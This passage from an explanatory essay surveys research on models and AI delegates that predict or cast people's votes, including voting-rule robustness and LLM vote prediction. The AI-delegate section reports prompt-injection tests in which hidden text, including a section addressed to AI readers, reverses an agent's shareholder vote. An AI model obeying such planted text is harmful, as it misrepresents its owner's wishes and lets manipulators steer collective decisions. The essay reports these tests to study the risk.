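An experiment in 2021 and 2024 suggests why. Respondents judged the same kinds of manifesto with party names attached at random. In 2021 the LDP's name raised the chance that respondents chose a manifesto by between 7.6 and 12.8 percentage points, depending on the position the manifesto contained. Manifestos with the Communist Party's policy of abolishing the security treaty with the United States won 41% of the time without a label and 54% under the LDP's name, although the LDP wants to strengthen the alliance. The effect was larger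 among people who trusted the LDP. In 2024, after scandals over party money, trust in the LDP fell and it lost votes, even though its platform had become more popular.

The right estimate for an organiser depends on what people are voting on. If the options are parties, a voter's trust in each party belongs in the utility, since the voter may reasonably value having an honest or competent government. If the options are policies, a vote for a party is poor evidence of support for its policies.

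The platform utilities are the same for people with the same recorded characteristics, and errors in these estimates make policy look less important than it is. Some of the LDP's apparent advantage may also come from policies that the surveys left out. Controlling for respondents' self-described ideology reduced the differences between the parties' fixed advantages by 15% to 30%, but large differences remained.

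### Virtual democracy

If a model predicts people's votes well enough, it can vote for them on questions they have never seen. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed doing this for decisions that come up too often or too quickly for a real vote. Their example is a self-driving car that cannot avoid an accident and must choose whom to endanger. The method has four steps:

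1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes, each described by features such as the number and ages of the victims.
2. Fit a random utility model to each person's answers, so that any new outcome gets a utility from its features.
3. Combine the individual models into one.
4. When a new case comes up, use the combined model to choose an outcome.

One set of Moral Machine data contains 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the website, or about 14 per person, which is too few to reveal much about any one individual. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) fits one model per country to the same data instead of one per person, and cites evidence that grouping people by country makes predictions of their answers more accurate.

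Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under the standard models of noise, the choice of voting rule hardly matters after the third step because all the common rules accept the option with the highest typical utility. But a combined model can hide disagreement, as a single model fitted to several blocs of voters does.

Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, kept each voter's model separate. They worked with a non-profit that decides which charity should receive each food donation. The voters were donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, and each made about 100 comparisons between possible recipients, described by seven features such as distance and the date of the last donation. The models predicted about 90% of such comparisons correctly. The researchers then asked which voting rules would give the same result on the predicted rankings as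 on the true ones.

They found that the Borda count tolerates prediction errors, while rules that follow head-to-head majorities, such as Copeland's, may not. Suppose the models predict the 100 voters' rankings, ordering neighbouring options in a person's ranking correctly 85% of the time and the top and bottom options 95% of the time, or about 88% of pairs overall. Among the 55 who rank A just above B, the models will put A ahead for only about 47. Among the 45 who rank B first and A last, they will put A ahead for about two. A truly beats B by 55 to 45 but is predicted to lose by 49 to 51. In a large electorate split the same way, Copeland would almost certainly elect A on the true rankings and B on the predicted ones. The Borda scores for B, A and C change from 145, 110 and 45 to about 136, 108 and 56, so their order stays the same.

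The proof applies when the options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, and the chance of a mistake then shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. It assumes that different voters' errors are independent. It shows only that Borda reproduces the result of the true rankings, which in case two is B, although A has the higher welfare.

### Language models that predict votes

Language models can work from the text of a proposal, whereas the earlier models need options with a fixed list of features. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested this with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 participants made 8,719 choices, about 33 each, between pairs drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro.

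The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the participants, then predicted the other half's choices using only profiles that listed characteristics such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The test therefore did not measure how well a person's earlier choices predict later ones. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the time, and the next best about 70%.

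The main baseline was a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The language models outperformed it in 21 of 24 comparisons. When both proposals came from the same candidate, the rule makes no prediction, and the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

Predictions also helped to estimate the group's overall preferences from a small sample. The choices of 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in how often each proposal won among all 267. Adding predicted choices for more people raised this to about 75%. The gain was larger when the model also had some of each person's choices and predicted the rest. This suggests that earlier choices add a good deal to a profile, although the 267 volunteers aren't representative of Brazil's population.

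All six models predicted left-wing and college-educated participants more accurately than others. In some tests, a model gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the order of the two proposals was switched. Without the extra training, the models always chose the first proposal.

Unequal accuracy matters most when the errors within a group are in the same direction. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two language models predict how Americans voted in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, using profiles of 1,978 to 5,141 survey respondents per election. About 85% of the predictions were right, but the predicted vote shares of some groups were wrong by 10 points or more. If a model misjudges 15 people in a group of 100, the group's predicted Democratic share is nearly correct when the errors are split almost evenly between the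 parties, but 15 points too high when the model wrongly predicts that all 15 voted Democratic.

These errors are shared, so they violate the independence that Kahng and colleagues assume. Asking the model several times and taking its most common answer did not help, nor did telling it to be fair, which in one case doubled a group's error. Leaving information out of the profiles sometimes helped. Removing gender cut the largest error for a gender group by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama, but removing race raised the average error for racial groups by over 40%. A researcher therefore has to check the predicted totals for each group against answers from real people.

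### AI delegates

An AI delegate learns one person's views and votes for that person or advises them. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a test in which thirty Stanford students voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing what the answers were for. A week later, each student explained their views to an AI agent, through as few as five long answers or a much longer interview. The agents then voted on the same ten proposals, and their votes matched their students' votes 62% of the time.

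The agents were compared with a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time. The class majority on each proposal would be a harder baseline to beat. If 70% of the class agreed on a typical proposal, predicting the majority's vote for every student would have been more accurate than the agents. Two agents matched all ten of their students' votes. If every agent had been right 62% of the time, the chance of two or more perfect scores among thirty would be about 3%, so some agents were probably better than others. The two students had pressed their agents for hard questions or had the agents argue with them, but two successes are too few to show that these techniques work.

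The class also put the agents in a mock legislature, where they could trade tokens for votes on three proposals. One agent voted against all its student's preferences without a clear explanation. Another changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. Others spent tokens on votes that were already going their way. The organisers concluded that an agent needs information about what its owner would fight for and what they would give up, which almost none of these agents had. An agent that predicts every yes and no correctly could still make bad trades, for the same reason that perfect accuracy on ballots cannot distinguish case one from case two.

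Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* reports a test in which a political scientist gave an AI agent an overview of their views on corporate governance. The agent voted as its owner would have on a contested proposal about human rights at Microsoft. The owner then added text to the proposal that people could not see, falsely claiming that big investors supported it, and the agent changed its vote. A single vote provides almost no evidence of the agent's accuracy, but the reversal shows that hidden text can mislead it.

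The same author wrote instructions for a second agent to imitate ISS, a firm that advises fund managers on how to vote. The agent agreed with ISS on over 90% of 35 real proposals. This figure may overstate the method's accuracy, because small changes in the instructions shifted it noticeably and the author mentions no separate proposals kept for a final test. The second agent was harder to mislead than the first, but it also reversed a vote when a section was added to the proposal telling AI readers that institutional investors considered the subject a priority.

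Shareholders are a natural group to try this on, because few of them vote. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, report that only 2% of eligible investors joined a pilot in which the fund company Vanguard let them choose a voting policy. They suggest that a language model should learn each investor's views from multiple-choice and open questions, update them regularly, and estimate the probability that the investor would support each proposal. The fund would then add up these probabilities, weighting each by the amount the investor has invested.

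The paper is a proposal and has no accuracy results, but it suggests comparing predictions with investors' real votes. Adding the predicted probabilities avoids the error of rounding each one to a vote. If 100 investors with equal votes each have a 60% chance of voting yes, rounding gives unanimous support instead of 60%. A prediction of 60% should not be read as a strength of preference, because it may mean that the investor is nearly indifferent or that the model has little information about them.

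Fulay and colleagues also hope that such models could predict how investors would vote if they had time to study a proposal. Held-out votes cannot test this, because people cast them without studying the proposals in that way. A fund would have to give a random sample of investors the time and information to do so, then compare their votes with the predictions.

### The costs of being modelled

Using a record to cast later votes changes the incentives of everyone involved. In the food donation system, recipients were among the voters whose answers trained the models. A recipient far from most donors could gain by claiming that distance doesn't matter, and the false answers would influence every later donation, not just one. Measuring accuracy on held-out comparisons would not reveal this, because a model can easily predict false answers if they are consistent.

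People who write proposals have a reason to word them to appeal to the models. Free Systems imagines a campaign that tests a ballot measure's wording on the main AI systems before the election. If three systems cast most shareholders' votes, a company would need to persuade three models instead of millions of people. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, warns that attackers can write text that changes a digital twin's behavior and therefore the collective result. Free Systems recommends that people use AI as one adviser among several, and that it warn them whenever small changes of wording would reverse its advice.

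Voters may also stop paying attention. Fulay and colleagues fear that people who hand over their votes will gradually lose the ability to judge the issues, though they think investors who never voted might gain influence and become more interested. They want investors to see each decision and the reasons for it, and to be able to correct the model. It is also unclear who would be responsible when an AI representative misreports its owner's wishes.

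These works discuss privacy much less. Gudiño and colleagues mention cryptographic methods for protecting voters, and object that companies keep the training data for many language models secret. In the Stanford class, each agent's instructions included a file of the student's answers, word for word, and students put their agents in a repository shared by the class. A similar file for every citizen would create a record of each person's political opinions, which a secret ballot does not.

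Better predictions also require people to disclose more. Fulay and colleagues cite evidence that long interviews make language models more accurate and less biased, and they expect investors to face a trade-off between spending less time teaching a model and having it represent them well. Gudiño and colleagues note that people differ greatly in how much text and video they produce, so a system that learns from this material will represent some people better than others. Someone who keeps their opinions private would then have a less accurate delegate.
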